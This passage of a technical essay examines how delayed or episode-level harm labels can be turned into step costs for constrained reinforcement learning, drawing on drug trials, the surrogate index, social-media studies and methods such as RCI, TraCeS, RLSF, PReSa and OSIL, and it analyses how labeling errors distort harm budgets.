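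The researchers then tried to follow everyone for at least a year after treatment ended, and reached 84%. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular or related causes in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The ratio between the groups didn't change much over time, and the data fit an early rise in risk that lasted for a year after patients stopped taking the drug. But according to MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*, the researchers cautioned that the numbers were too small to show exactly when the risk began and ended.

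When events are this few, leaving out a handful can change the estimate. In an earlier trial, rofecoxib patients had 17 recorded heart attacks and patients on another painkiller had four. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) disclosed in *Expression of Concern* that the published article had left out three more, all in the rofecoxib group. Including them raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00. The editors had believed these three heart attacks happened too late to be included, until a memorandum showed that at least two of the article's authors knew about them four and a half months before publication.

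Routine medical records might have revealed the danger of rofecoxib sooner. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) studied British patients who had taken rofecoxib and later had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared each patient's rofecoxib use in the three months before the event with that patient's use in earlier periods, so stable differences between people canceled out. Rofecoxib use was associated with an 83% higher risk, and the association first became statistically significant with two years of data after the drug went on sale.

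The two-year figure may be too optimistic. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising prescriptions inflate this kind of estimate, because patients are then more likely to be taking the drug in any later period. Prescriptions tend to rise in a new drug's first two years. The estimate at two years was a nearly fourfold risk, far above the final estimate. A comparison of current users with people who had stopped more than six months earlier showed an increase of only 18% and took three years to reach significance. That comparison could underestimate the increase, since people who had stopped may still have been at higher risk.

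### Predicting late harm from early measurements

Waiting years for labels is often impractical. Online experiments typically last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which draws on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. A surrogate index offers a shortcut by combining several early measurements into a prediction of the late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out how it works:

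1. In older data that include the late outcome, fit a model that predicts it from the early measurements.
2. In a new experiment, use this model to calculate a predicted late outcome for each person.
3. Compare the average prediction with and without the treatment.

The result is correct if three assumptions hold. The treatment must be as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, and the early measurements must predict the late outcome equally well in the old and new groups. The third assumption, surrogacy, is the hardest to defend. It requires that the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome pass through what the early measurements capture. Athey and colleagues note that surrogacy can't be tested with the data the method is designed for, because those data don't include both the treatment and the late outcome for any one person.

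In a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s, a cost label based on extra heartbeats would have rewarded treatments that increased deaths. People with extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 10% of patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 4% of other patients, and that a drug stops the extra beats in 80% of those who take it. A surrogate index would predict that the drug reduces deaths from 10% to 5.2%. The real drugs did suppress the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* explains, but they also caused fatal heart rhythms. Among 1,498 patients, those on two of the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on a placebo, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, and the researchers stopped the trial after an average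 of ten months.

Unrecorded causes create a different problem. People with more free time may use a platform more this week and also be more likely to stay for a year. If free time isn't recorded, its effect on retention looks like an effect of early use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change can then raise early use and predicted retention while actual retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for these cases.

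When surrogacy roughly holds, the method can save a lot of time. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training experiment with 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 in the control group. Over nine years, the program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first six quarters, using data from three other places, gave a similar estimate with a 35% smaller standard error. The test was somewhat easy because those six quarters also make up a sixth of the nine-year average the index had to predict.

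*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test at Netflix, with 1,098 experimental versions of the service. Decisions based on a 14-day index matched those based on 63 days of data about 95% of the time. Of the versions that the index would have launched, 79% also passed at 63 days, and the index would have launched 65% of all the versions that passed then. These figures imply that only about a tenth of the versions passed, so a rule that never launched anything would have matched about 90% of the time.

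A cost label has to identify the versions that made things worse. Launch recommendations based on the index never included a version that was significantly worse at 63 days. But the paper's rounded percentages imply that the index identified at most about half of the significantly worse versions and showed no clear difference for the rest. The metric also averaged daily observations of users and did not measure harm to them.

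Most of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. They listed changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, which is a problem for safety labels. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the rules that demote clickbait and similar material. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even for checking a surrogate.

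### Harm that no single case shows

In the Vioxx (rofecoxib) trial, the drug group had 46 blood-clot events, about 20 more than the placebo group's rate would predict. Nobody can say which of the 46 the drug caused, because a heart attack caused by the drug looks like any other. The trial could still detect the difference because the drug nearly doubled the risk of a fairly common event.

Now suppose a change to an online service raises the rate of some serious harm from 1.0 to 1.2 per 100,000 exposures. In 50 million exposures, that adds 100 harms to the 500 that would have happened anyway. The number of exposures needed in each arm of an experiment is approximately:

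n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, and 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

| New rate per 100,000 (old rate 1.0) | Extra harms in 50 million exposures | Exposures needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50 | 165 million |
| 1.2 | 100 | 43 million |
| 1.5 | 250 | 8 million |
| 2.0 | 500 | 2.4 million |

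Detecting the rise to 1.2 takes about 86 million exposures across the two arms, more than the 50 million in the example. A service could do this damage to all its users and never have enough data to prove it. The formula also assumes that exposures are independent, so repeated exposures of the same people may provide less evidence.

### Measuring harm in groups

If no individual case can carry the label, the alternative is to label a group, such as everyone in a city who used a product in a given month. The label is then a harm rate, and its value as evidence depends on what the analyst compares it with:

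| Source of the label | Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized rollout | Groups chosen by lottery to get the change or not | One group's change doesn't affect the other group |
| Staggered rollout | Places that got the change early and late, before and after | Without the change, both would have followed the same trend |
| Population survey | The same questions asked year after year | Nothing else changed that affects the answers |

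A randomized rollout gives the most trustworthy label, but randomizing individuals can miss harm that spreads between people. If a feature makes teenagers crueler to classmates who don't use it, outcomes worsen in both arms and the measured difference shrinks. Randomizing whole schools or cities captures this effect but requires a larger sample. If outcomes within a group are correlated, the required number of exposures grows by a factor of 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation. With 10,000 exposures per group, a correlation of 0.0001 roughly doubles the number required.

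Surveys can detect harms that logs don't record, such as loneliness or poor sleep. They usually can't isolate the cause, though running one throughout a staggered rollout can help.

### Facebook comes to college

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this combination in *Social Media and Mental Health*. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before opening to the general public in September 2006. The researchers linked the dates when it reached 775 American colleges to 17 rounds of a student health survey, according to Medical Xpress (2022), and examined how students' answers changed at each college after it arrived. They estimated that Facebook's arrival increased depression by 9% and generalized anxiety disorder by 12%. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had affected their academic work.

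Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations on the study's overall index. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student with Facebook would score worse than a random student without it about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if Facebook had no effect. An effect of that size could matter a great deal across millions of students, but a counselor couldn't detect it by meeting one of them.

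The main criticism is about the assumption about trends. Suppose (with invented numbers) that depression rises from 20% to 24% at colleges that get Facebook and from 15% to 17% at colleges still waiting for it. Subtracting one change from the other gives an effect of two percentage points. But if depression would have grown by the same proportion everywhere without Facebook, it would have reached 22.7% at the first colleges, and the effect is only 1.3 points. Researchers can't tell from the survey which trend those colleges would have followed.

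Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, argues that this matters because elite universities got Facebook first and many community colleges got it last. Students at the first group of colleges to get Facebook already had worse mental health scores before it existed, by about as much as its estimated effect. Without that group, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, which is compatible with no effect. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook, still considers the approach promising compared with most research on the subject.

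Braghieri and colleagues replied that excluding the first colleges could make the estimate too low, because their students had Facebook for longest and may have been more vulnerable to it. That is a fair point about the size of the effect, but as Eckles responds, students at higher risk are also more likely to have followed a different trend without Facebook. The study is good reason to look for harm, but its estimate seems too uncertain to use as a cost. It also covers an early version of Facebook with no feed of posts, so it is little help in deciding how a modern platform should rank them.

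### From a group effect to the cost of one decision

The simplest conversion divides the total harm equally among the decisions. If a change adds 100 harms in 50 million exposures, each exposure gets a cost of 0.000002. The labels add up to the right total, but since every exposure has the same cost, the learner has no reason to choose one over another and can lower the total only by making fewer exposures.

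Suppose that all 100 extra harms fall on 1% of the exposures, for example those of people with an eating disorder. The correct cost is then 0.0002 for these exposures and 0 for the rest. The harm is also much easier to detect when this group is studied separately. If the group's rate was 1.0 per 100,000 before the change, it rises to 21, and an experiment needs only about 43,000 exposures from the group in each arm. But the analyst has to pick the group in advance, because a search through hundreds of groups will by chance turn up some that look harmed. The platform also has to know who belongs to the group, which may require sensitive health data.

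Equal shares are also doubtful because harm often depends on how exposures accumulate. In the Vioxx trial, patients took the drug for an average of 2.4 years and had about 16 extra events per 1,000 patients. Dividing these equally gives each daily dose a cost of about 0.00002. If the risk began only after 18 months, the early doses did no harm by themselves, although they may have contributed to the harm from later ones. If it began at once, even a short prescription should have a cost from the first day. We can't tell from the trial which costs are right, even though its total is fairly well established.

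The Facebook estimate is even harder to divide because it measures the effect of a whole campus gaining access. A student could be worse off because friends had moved their social lives online, regardless of what that student saw on the site. In that case, removing one post might do nothing, even though removing the entire service would help.

A platform can instead assign a single cost to each policy as a whole. It can release each new policy in randomly chosen cities, compare harm there with harm elsewhere, and reject the policy if the difference exceeds the budget. This avoids inventing a cost for each decision, but it yields only one label per policy, possibly after months, and people in the chosen cities bear any harm in the meantime.

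## How does one verdict on an episode become a cost for each step?

A reviewer can often tell within a minute or two that a drive went wrong, but scoring every step could take hours. Most constrained learning methods need those step scores because a policy chooses one action at a time. For example, a log might contain a 1,000-step drive that ended when the safety driver took over, with a single label of 1 for the whole drive.

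An analyst could put the entire cost on the last step. The other 999 steps would then have a cost of 0, including the one where the car began to drift toward a cyclist. Giving every step a cost of 1 goes too far the other way, since the policy would also pay for waiting at a red light a minute earlier. More careful methods compare many episodes. If drifting appears mostly in drives that went wrong, while waiting at a red light is equally common in good and bad drives, drifting should get more of the cost. (Other methods avoid step costs and select whole episodes to learn from.)

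### Spreading the cost backward

Gelo and colleagues call their method Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI). It needs a verdict on each episode and, for unsafe ones, the first unsafe step, where the recording is cut off. It then works as follows:

1. A sequence model, which reads an episode in order, learns to predict the episode's total cost.
2. The model makes a new prediction after every step. The change from the previous prediction becomes the cost of that step.
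3. A correction at the last step makes the step costs add up to the verdict.

Here is an invented drive, shortened to four steps, with a verdict of 1:

| What happens | Predicted total cost | Step cost |
|---|---|---|
| The car follows its lane | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| It speeds up | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| It drifts toward a cyclist | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| The safety driver takes over | 0.90 | 0.30 + 0.10 correction = 0.40 |

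If the car had steered back into its lane instead, the prediction might have fallen to 0.20 and the verdict would have been 0. The last step would then get a cost of −0.40, plus a correction of −0.20. Together, these would cancel the 0.60 from the earlier steps, so the policy would get credit for the recovery.

The paper's training formula penalizes errors only in the prediction for a complete recording, but the step costs come from the predictions made along the way. Unsafe recordings also stop early, so a model trained with this formula might learn to predict danger from a recording's short length rather than from the actions in it.

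### Does the best policy stay the same?

Gelo and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged if the step costs of every episode add up to its verdict. Every policy then has the same expected cost as before, so the same policies meet the budget.

The proof adds up costs without discounting, but the paper defines the problem with a discount, which gives later steps less weight. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a cost of 1 at step 100 counts as 0.99^100, or 0.366. Moving half of it to step 50 raises the discounted total:

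0.5 × 0.99^50 + 0.5 × 0.99^100 = 0.303 + 0.183 = 0.486

A policy that always causes this harm at step 100 would meet a budget of 0.4 before redistribution and exceed it afterward.

Harmless episodes can gain a cost too. Let p_t be the model's prediction after step t, γ the discount and T the last step, counting from 0. Redistribution then raises the discounted total by:

(1 − γ) × (p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + … + γ^(T−1)p_(T−1))

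If the prediction stays at 0.5 until step 100 and the drive then ends safely, its discounted cost is 0.32 instead of 0. As long as the predictions don't fall below zero, the error can only make a policy look more dangerous than it is. That is better than making it look safer, but it can still change which policy comes out best, because it penalizes drives that look risky for a long time even if nothing happens. Multiplying a cost by γ^(T−t) when it moves from step T to an earlier step t corrects the error. In the example where half the cost moves to step 50, that half becomes 0.303 before discounting, and the total discounted cost returns to 0.366.

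Another gap in the proof is that it treats the cost as a function of the current state and action, but the sequence model's predictions depend on everything that came before. Suppose two cars are equally close to a cyclist, one after a slow drift and the other after a sudden swerve. The drifting car has already incurred most of its cost, so its current step adds little, while the same step adds a lot for the car that swerved. A learner that uses only the current state and action will average the two, so the totals may no longer match for a new policy that drifts more often than the recorded drivers did.

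Even where the proof holds, it doesn't show that the cost goes to the right steps. The correction at the end makes the total correct however bad the predictions are, so the result would hold even for a model that predicted at random. The practical reason to redistribute the cost is that future cost is hard for an algorithm to estimate when nearly every step has a cost of 0.

The experiments suggest that redistribution helps. Gelo and colleagues used a simulated highway and a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a spherical hazard, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. When they left the whole cost on the last step, the learned cost was close to zero even when the car was already dangerously near another vehicle. With RCI, the cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. They report roughly five times fewer violations and no statistically significant loss of reward, although a moderate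 loss could go unnoticed in so few training runs.

They also trained policies under several budgets and reported on the one with the fewest violations. Finding that policy requires running the candidates, which is easy in a simulator but hard to justify in a hospital. Under the strictest budget shown, the policy kept a large distance from other vehicles and left the highway entirely. This satisfies a rule about distance to other vehicles, but most passengers would consider it unsafe.

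### The chance that nothing has gone wrong yet

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, instead estimate the probability that an episode has not yet become unacceptable. A network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors so far is this probability. The cost of a step is the negative natural logarithm of its factor, which turns the product into a sum:

| Step | Factor | Probability of no violation so far | Cost |
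|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.511 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.564 | 0.051 |

Nearly all of the total cost of 0.572 comes from step 2. A factor of 1 means the step added no evidence of a violation, even if the episode already looked bad.

The user chooses only what share of episodes should be acceptable, and the labeler doesn't need to define a cost or a budget in advance. Low and colleagues use 90%, which sets a budget of −log 0.9, or 0.105, on the average total cost per episode. If the estimated probabilities are right, a policy that meets this budget also meets the 90% target, but some policies that meet the target exceed the budget. For example, suppose 95 of 100 episodes are certain to be acceptable and the other five each have a 1% chance of being acceptable. About 95% are then acceptable, but the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the budget.

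Since no factor can be greater than 1, the method assumes that a violation can't be undone. This suits a crash, or a limit on total cost when no step can have a negative cost. It suits a hospital stay less well if the reviewer judges how the patient is doing at each point. A patient whose kidneys fail on Tuesday and recover by Friday would go from unacceptable back to acceptable, which the model can't represent. The reviewer would have to answer a different question, such as whether the patient has had any kidney failure so far.

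*TraCeS* handles history better than RCI does. Its network keeps a running summary of the episode, which both the policy and the cost estimate receive. The same situation can therefore have a different cost depending on how the car got there, and the learner doesn't have to average over the possible histories.

The main experiments label each episode every 20 steps, or every five in the shorter tasks, so an episode of 1,000 steps has 50 labels rather than one. A human reviewer could stop at the first bad checkpoint, because every later one is bad too, but would still have to find it. The method also needs new labels throughout training. It runs the current policy, picks the episodes with the most uncertain cost estimates and requests labels for them. With hospital data, producing those episodes would require treating patients with a partly trained policy.

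Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks in which an episode became unacceptable if its total cost exceeded 25. The method had no access to the true costs or the limit, yet its average cost stayed below 25 in all 12 tasks. A simpler method with the same information stayed below 25 in five. A standard algorithm with access to the true costs exceeded the limit in five tasks; such algorithms tend to oscillate around a limit. It earned more reward than the method in 11 of the tasks, by up to about a quarter.

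The method aimed to keep 90% of episodes acceptable, and an average cost below the limit of 25 doesn't show that it did. In one task the average was 24.7, so a good share of its episodes may have exceeded the limit. Sparser labels also made the results worse. With a single label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes, the average cost exceeded the limit in two of four tasks and reached 50.8 in one of them.

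The inferred costs tend to peak near the step at which the true total passes 25, which is when the verdict changes. Low and colleagues present this as a sign that the method finds the right moment, but each costly step in these tasks has the same true cost of 1, so the step that takes the total past 25 is no worse than the costly steps before it. In a hospital with a limit on total time at low blood pressure, such a method might put most of the cost on the minute that crossed the limit and very little on the hours before. Low and colleagues describe their step costs as a stand-in that is useful for control, not as a recovery of the hidden true costs.

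### Letting each step inherit the label

Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), an older method from Chirra and colleagues (2024), treats the problem as ordinary classification. It gives every step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the labeled steps. Chirra and colleagues considered multiplying the step probabilities, as *TraCeS* does, but found the product unstable over long segments. If each of 500 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is about 0.7%.

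With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step approaches:

chance of being safe = times in safe segments / (times in safe segments + times in unsafe segments)

A step gets a cost of 1 if its estimated chance of being safe is below one half. Suppose that driving in the left lane is harmless but occurs 60 times in unsafe segments and 40 times in safe ones. Its estimated chance of being safe is 40%, so it gets a cost of 1. A truly unsafe step always gets a cost of 1, because it never occurs in a correctly labeled safe segment. The inferred costs can therefore be too high but never too low, so a policy that meets the budget under them also meets it under the true costs. This guarantee requires correct labels and data on every situation.

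Overestimating the costs may produce a policy that avoids the left lane for no reason. Chirra and colleagues tried raising the budget to compensate, which improved results in the task where they tested it. But the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody can measure without the true costs.

Like *TraCeS*, RLSF requests new labels during training, and it must be given the budget. It requests labels for episodes that contain enough situations the labeler hasn't seen before, so the number of requests falls as the policy stabilizes. In seven of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF reached roughly 80% of the performance of the best run with known costs. A cost function learned with one simulated robot also worked about as well as the true costs for training a robot with a different body.

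One label covered a whole episode in seven of the benchmark tasks. In the four tasks with obstacles, and in separate tests of lane changes, blocked roads and overtaking, the researchers labeled every step instead. An untrained policy drove so badly that every longer segment would have been unsafe, leaving no safe segments to compare them with. Unfortunately, driving is also Chirra and colleagues' main example of a task whose cost function is hard to write, and the method still needed a label for every step there.

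### Skipping the step costs

The Preference and Safety Alignment method (PReSa) by Gong and colleagues works from a fixed log and never calculates a step cost. For each pair of segments, a labeler says which one does the task better and whether each one is safe. Training then adjusts the policy directly. It scores a segment by how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions than a reference policy that imitates the log:

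score = sum over steps of β log(π(action) / π_ref(action))

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities under the new policy and the reference policy, and β sets the scale. The full version can also discount later steps. Training raises the scores of safe segments and lowers those of unsafe ones, while a Lagrange multiplier balances this against task preferences.

This avoids errors in a separate cost model, but the method must still handle credit assignment. An unsafe label lowers the score of the whole segment, including its harmless actions. Much as in RLSF, harmless actions regain their scores only if they also appear in enough safe segments.

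In tests with 10,000 segment pairs and labels computed from known costs, PReSa met the cost limit in 31 of 38 tasks. An adaptation of *Safe RLHF* that learned separate reward and cost models met it in at most 12, though PReSa's average reward was lower in all three groups of tasks. The paper's main table understates PReSa's average cost in one group because it covers only ten selected tasks out of 21. On a scale where 1 is the limit, the average was 0.78 for those ten tasks but 1.23 for all 21.

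### Learning from a folder of bad episodes

*OSIL*, by Burnwal and colleagues, needs even less from labelers. They supply a small set of unwanted episodes, and the rest of the log stays unlabeled. The method learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each step by comparing stretches from the two sets. If C_N is the total for a stretch of an unwanted episode and C_U is the total for a stretch from the rest of the log, training tries to bring this probability close to 1:

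exp(C_N) / (exp(C_N) + exp(C_U))

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, it is 0.88. Some episodes in the unlabeled set are as bad as the unwanted ones, so some of these comparisons are wrong. Burnwal and colleagues argue that the ranking is still right on average, which is reasonable if the unwanted episodes are worse than most episodes in the log.

A second training objective makes the network represent steps from the same stretch similarly. This improved results but may make a harmful step harder to distinguish from the harmless ones around it.

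Rankings also don't give cost a natural unit. For example, adding 0.1 to the cost of every step leaves the comparison unchanged if the two stretches are equally long. This matters less here because the final training rule has no cost budget. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions and adds a cost penalty that grows when the policy's estimated cost is higher than the log's. The method can therefore aim to be safer than past drivers, but a company can't use it to specify a harm rate below 5%. The method also assumes that the task was done well in most recorded episodes, since the policy copies them.

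In six simulated tasks, the policies had costs close to those of a method that knew the true rewards and costs. In one task, Burnwal and colleagues also reduced the number of unwanted episodes from 50 to five, and the results got gradually worse. A model can't learn much about kinds of unwanted behavior that are missing from its examples, and a set of five is likely to leave some out.

### What labelers have to provide

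| Method | What labelers provide | New labels during training? | What the method produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCI (Gelo and colleagues) | A verdict on each episode and the first unsafe step | No | Step costs |
| TraCeS (Low and colleagues) | Acceptable or not, at checkpoints or at the end | Yes | Step costs |
| RLSF (Chirra and colleagues) | Safe or unsafe for each segment, plus a known budget | Yes | Step costs |
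| PReSa (Gong and colleagues) | Safe or unsafe for each segment, and which of two does the task better | No | A policy |
| OSIL (Burnwal and colleagues) | A small set of unwanted episodes | No | Step costs and a policy |

For a hospital or car company with an existing log, it probably matters most whether a method needs new labels during training. TraCeS and RLSF need labels for episodes that the new policy has just produced, so reviewing more old charts can't replace them. RCI fits takeover logs fairly well, because a takeover supplies both the verdict and a stopping point, although drivers often take over too late or without need. OSIL seems the easiest to start with, since many organizations already keep a file of their worst cases.

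### How much of the evidence comes from people?

Nearly all the labels in these five studies come from a simulator's own cost function. The stops for RCI are automatic, a script answers the questions for RLSF, and the unwanted episodes for OSIL come from a benchmark that records every cost. These labels therefore lack the errors that human fatigue and disagreement would cause, except where researchers add errors on purpose.

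Low and colleagues ran a small study in which a person watched a simulated two-legged robot and recorded whether it fell within 150 steps. They turned off the ordinary reward, so the policy learned only from the safety labels. They trained each method three times, with 100 labeled episodes per run. The person then judged ten new episodes from each run without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed up in 20 of 30 episodes with TraCeS (66.7%), 15 with RLSF (50.0%) and 10 with the simpler method (33.3%). TraCeS's five-episode lead over RLSF could easily be chance.

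Gong and colleagues collected human labels for simulated drives through an intersection and around a U-turn. Human judges who didn't know which method they were watching rated 87% of PReSa's drives at the intersection and 83% of its U-turns as safe. The figures were 70% and 55% for the adaptation of *Safe RLHF*, and 80% and 73% for a method trained on a single overall preference covering both progress and safety. These results fit the idea that labelers should judge safety separately, but the test used only ten drives per method across three training runs.

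Neither study used records of real patients, vehicles or posts. A robot falling over is also unusually easy to label as a failure. These methods have not been tested on logs where reviewers often disagree about an episode and the harm appears long after the last step.

### Harmful steps and steps that come before harm

All five methods look for actions that are more common in bad episodes than in good ones. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that RCI finds statistical associations rather than causes. The other four methods have the same limitation, and collecting more episodes doesn't remove it.

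Both RCI and RLSF can assign a cost to a treatment that saves lives. In the invented example of 200 patients with septic shock, those on a high dose of norepinephrine died more often, but only because doctors gave it mostly to the gravely ill. Suppose a sequence model has no data on how ill each patient was. Its predicted cost starts at the overall death rate of 0.485, then rises to 0.68 after a high dose or falls to 0.33 after a lower one. RCI would therefore give the high dose a cost of 0.19 and the lower dose a credit of 0.16, although the high dose was saving lives. RLSF would give every high dose a cost of 1, because most high doses occurred in stays that ended in death.

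If the record does include severity, the signs are correct. The prediction for a gravely ill patient is 0.78 before the choice of dose, and it falls to 0.75 with the high dose or rises to 0.90 with the lower one. The sequence model can correct only for what is in the record, and doctors often choose a dose partly because of how the patient looks.

The timing of predicted costs can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a car speeds past a row of parked vans and hits a child who steps out. Most drivers who speed past parked vans hit nobody, so the predicted cost hardly changes until the child appears, and then it jumps. The largest cost goes to a step when braking could no longer help. The decision to speed gets a small cost, which may be right on average over all such drives but poorly reflects speeding's role in causing this crash.

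In a simulator, researchers could test for causes by replaying an episode with one action changed and checking whether the verdict changes. Chirra et al. and Low et al. instead compare the inferred costs with the simulator's costs or with the moment of violation. This is a good check of whether the costs fall in the right place, but it doesn't show which action caused the violation. Nobody can replay a hospital stay, but an analyst could still use the inferred costs to choose which ten minutes of a long chart a clinician should read first, and then ask whether a different decision at that point would have helped.

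## What do wrong labels do to a constrained policy?

A solver compares the average of the labels with the budget, so errors in the labels change how much real harm a policy may do. The simplest case is a labeler with the same error rates everywhere. Let p be the true share of harmful episodes, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The labeler marks a share s of the harmful episodes and a share f of the harmless ones:

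labeled harm rate = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

The labeled budget therefore has to be f + (s − f)d to hold true harm to d. In the invented hospital with 1,000 stays, s was 80% and f was 10%, so a true budget of 10% corresponds to a labeled budget of 17%. The hospital's labeled rate of 13.5% is above 10% but within 17%, which is the correct result because its true rate is 5%.

Here is what happens to a 2% budget under different error rates:

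| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Labeled budget that holds true harm to 2% | True harm allowed by a labeled budget of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 5% | 6.5% | No policy qualifies |

If the labeler misses half of the harm and never raises a false alarm, a policy can do twice the permitted harm and still appear to comply. With a false positive rate of 5%, even a policy that never harms anyone has a labeled rate of 5%, so it can't meet a 2% budget. The multiplier λ then keeps rising, as it does when the budget is set below the rate of unavoidable deaths. With a step size of 0.01, each update adds 0.01 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.0003 to λ, and after 10,000 updates the policy gives up 3 units of reward to avoid each unit of labeled cost. Eventually it settles on the least harmful behavior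 available, even if that behavior is useless, such as keeping a car parked.

In the fourth row, the labeled rate matches the true rate only because missed harms and false alarms happen to cancel out at a true rate of about 2%. At a true rate of 10%, the same labeler would report 5.9%. A labeled total that matches the true total is therefore weak evidence that the labels are good.

False positives on steps also make longer episodes look less safe, because longer episodes collect more of them. Suppose a hospital labels each four-hour step of a stay, and 1% of harmless steps get a cost of 1 by mistake. A harmless ten-day stay has 60 steps and an average cost of 0.6, while a harmless five-day stay averages 0.3. A policy that controls discharge could therefore halve its measured cost by sending patients home five days early.

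As long as s is greater than f, uniform errors don't change which of two policies looks safer, but they make the difference harder to detect. To distinguish a policy with a 2% harm rate from one with 4%, an analyst needs about 1,100 episodes from each if the labels are perfect. With the hospital's error rates, the labeled harm rates are 11.4% and 12.8%, and the analyst needs about 8,500 episodes from each.

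### Why false alarms swamp rare harms

Most harms worth a budget are rare, so false positives usually outnumber misses, as they did in the invented hospital (95 against 10). In general, the labels overstate harm whenever the true rate is below:

f / (1 − s + f)

For the hospital's error rates this is 33%, so its labels would exaggerate any plausible rate of harm.

Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) studied this problem for preventable deaths in American hospitals, using published and unpublished studies and simulations based on them. Most estimates relied on one to three physicians per case. A majority vote of three physicians could produce an estimated rate 50% to 100% higher than a reliable measurement would, such as one with 50 reviewers per case. They concluded that estimates are usually too high when the true rate is below 20% and reliability is low to moderate.

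Their calculation assumes a reliability of about 0.45 for the average of three reviewers, which corresponds to about 0.21 for one reviewer. This is realistic, since *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* reports a reliability for a single judgment of 0.27 in the British data and 0.22 to 0.23 in the American data.

A majority vote doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 5% of deaths are preventable, and each physician has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 15%. One physician would call 17% of deaths preventable. If three physicians make independent mistakes, their majority has a sensitivity of 65% and a false positive rate of 6%, and it calls 9% of deaths preventable. The vote removes most of the false alarms, but the remaining ones still outnumber the real cases because they come from the 95% of deaths that weren't preventable. Under a budget of 6%, this hospital would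 be over the limit according to its labels, even though its true rate is 5%.

Rare harm doesn't guarantee an overestimate, though. In the Canadian study of 480 deaths, the figures imply an undercount, although Kobewka and colleagues warn that poor agreement inflates counts of rare events. Their statistical model gave each reviewer a sensitivity of 25% and a false positive rate of 0.6% for "possibly preventable" deaths. With those error rates, labels overstate harm only if the true rate is below 0.8%. The model estimated the true rate at 8.4%. At that rate, the formula predicts that reviewers would flag 2.6% of deaths, which matches the share of ratings above 50 on the 100-point scale.

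So these reviewers counted less than a third as many possibly preventable deaths as the model inferred. But Kobewka and colleagues think better care would have prevented only a fraction of the 8.4%. If that fraction is below about a third, the reviewers overcounted the deaths that better care would have prevented. An analyst therefore needs to know both error rates, and what the label is meant to record, before deciding whether to raise or lower the budget.

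### When one action's harm is easier to miss

Uniform errors are the easy case, because one adjustment to the budget corrects them. Real labelers usually miss some kinds of harm more than others. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions and false positives never occur:

- Action A does harm 1% of the time, and the labels record all of it.
- Action B does harm 6% of the time and earns more reward, but the labels record only a quarter of its harm.

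Action B's labeled harm rate is 1.5%, so both actions appear to fit within a 2% budget. The policy therefore always picks B and causes harm 6% of the time, three times the budget. With correct labels, it would pick B only 20% of the time.

An analyst who suspects missed harm might audit the log and correct for the average sensitivity. Suppose A makes up 90% of the log. In 1,000 episodes, A does harm nine times, all of them labeled, and B does harm six times, of which 1.5 are labeled on average. The labels thus record 10.5 of 15 harms, or 70%. The analyst lowers the labeled budget from 2% to 1.4%, which hardly helps:

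| Labels and budget | How often the policy picks B | Labeled harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, budget 2% | 20% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Flawed labels, budget 2% | 100% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Flawed labels, budget 1.4% | 80% | 1.4% | 5.0% |

The labels record 70% of the harm in the log but only 28% of the harm under the new policy, which chooses B eight times as often as B appears in the log.

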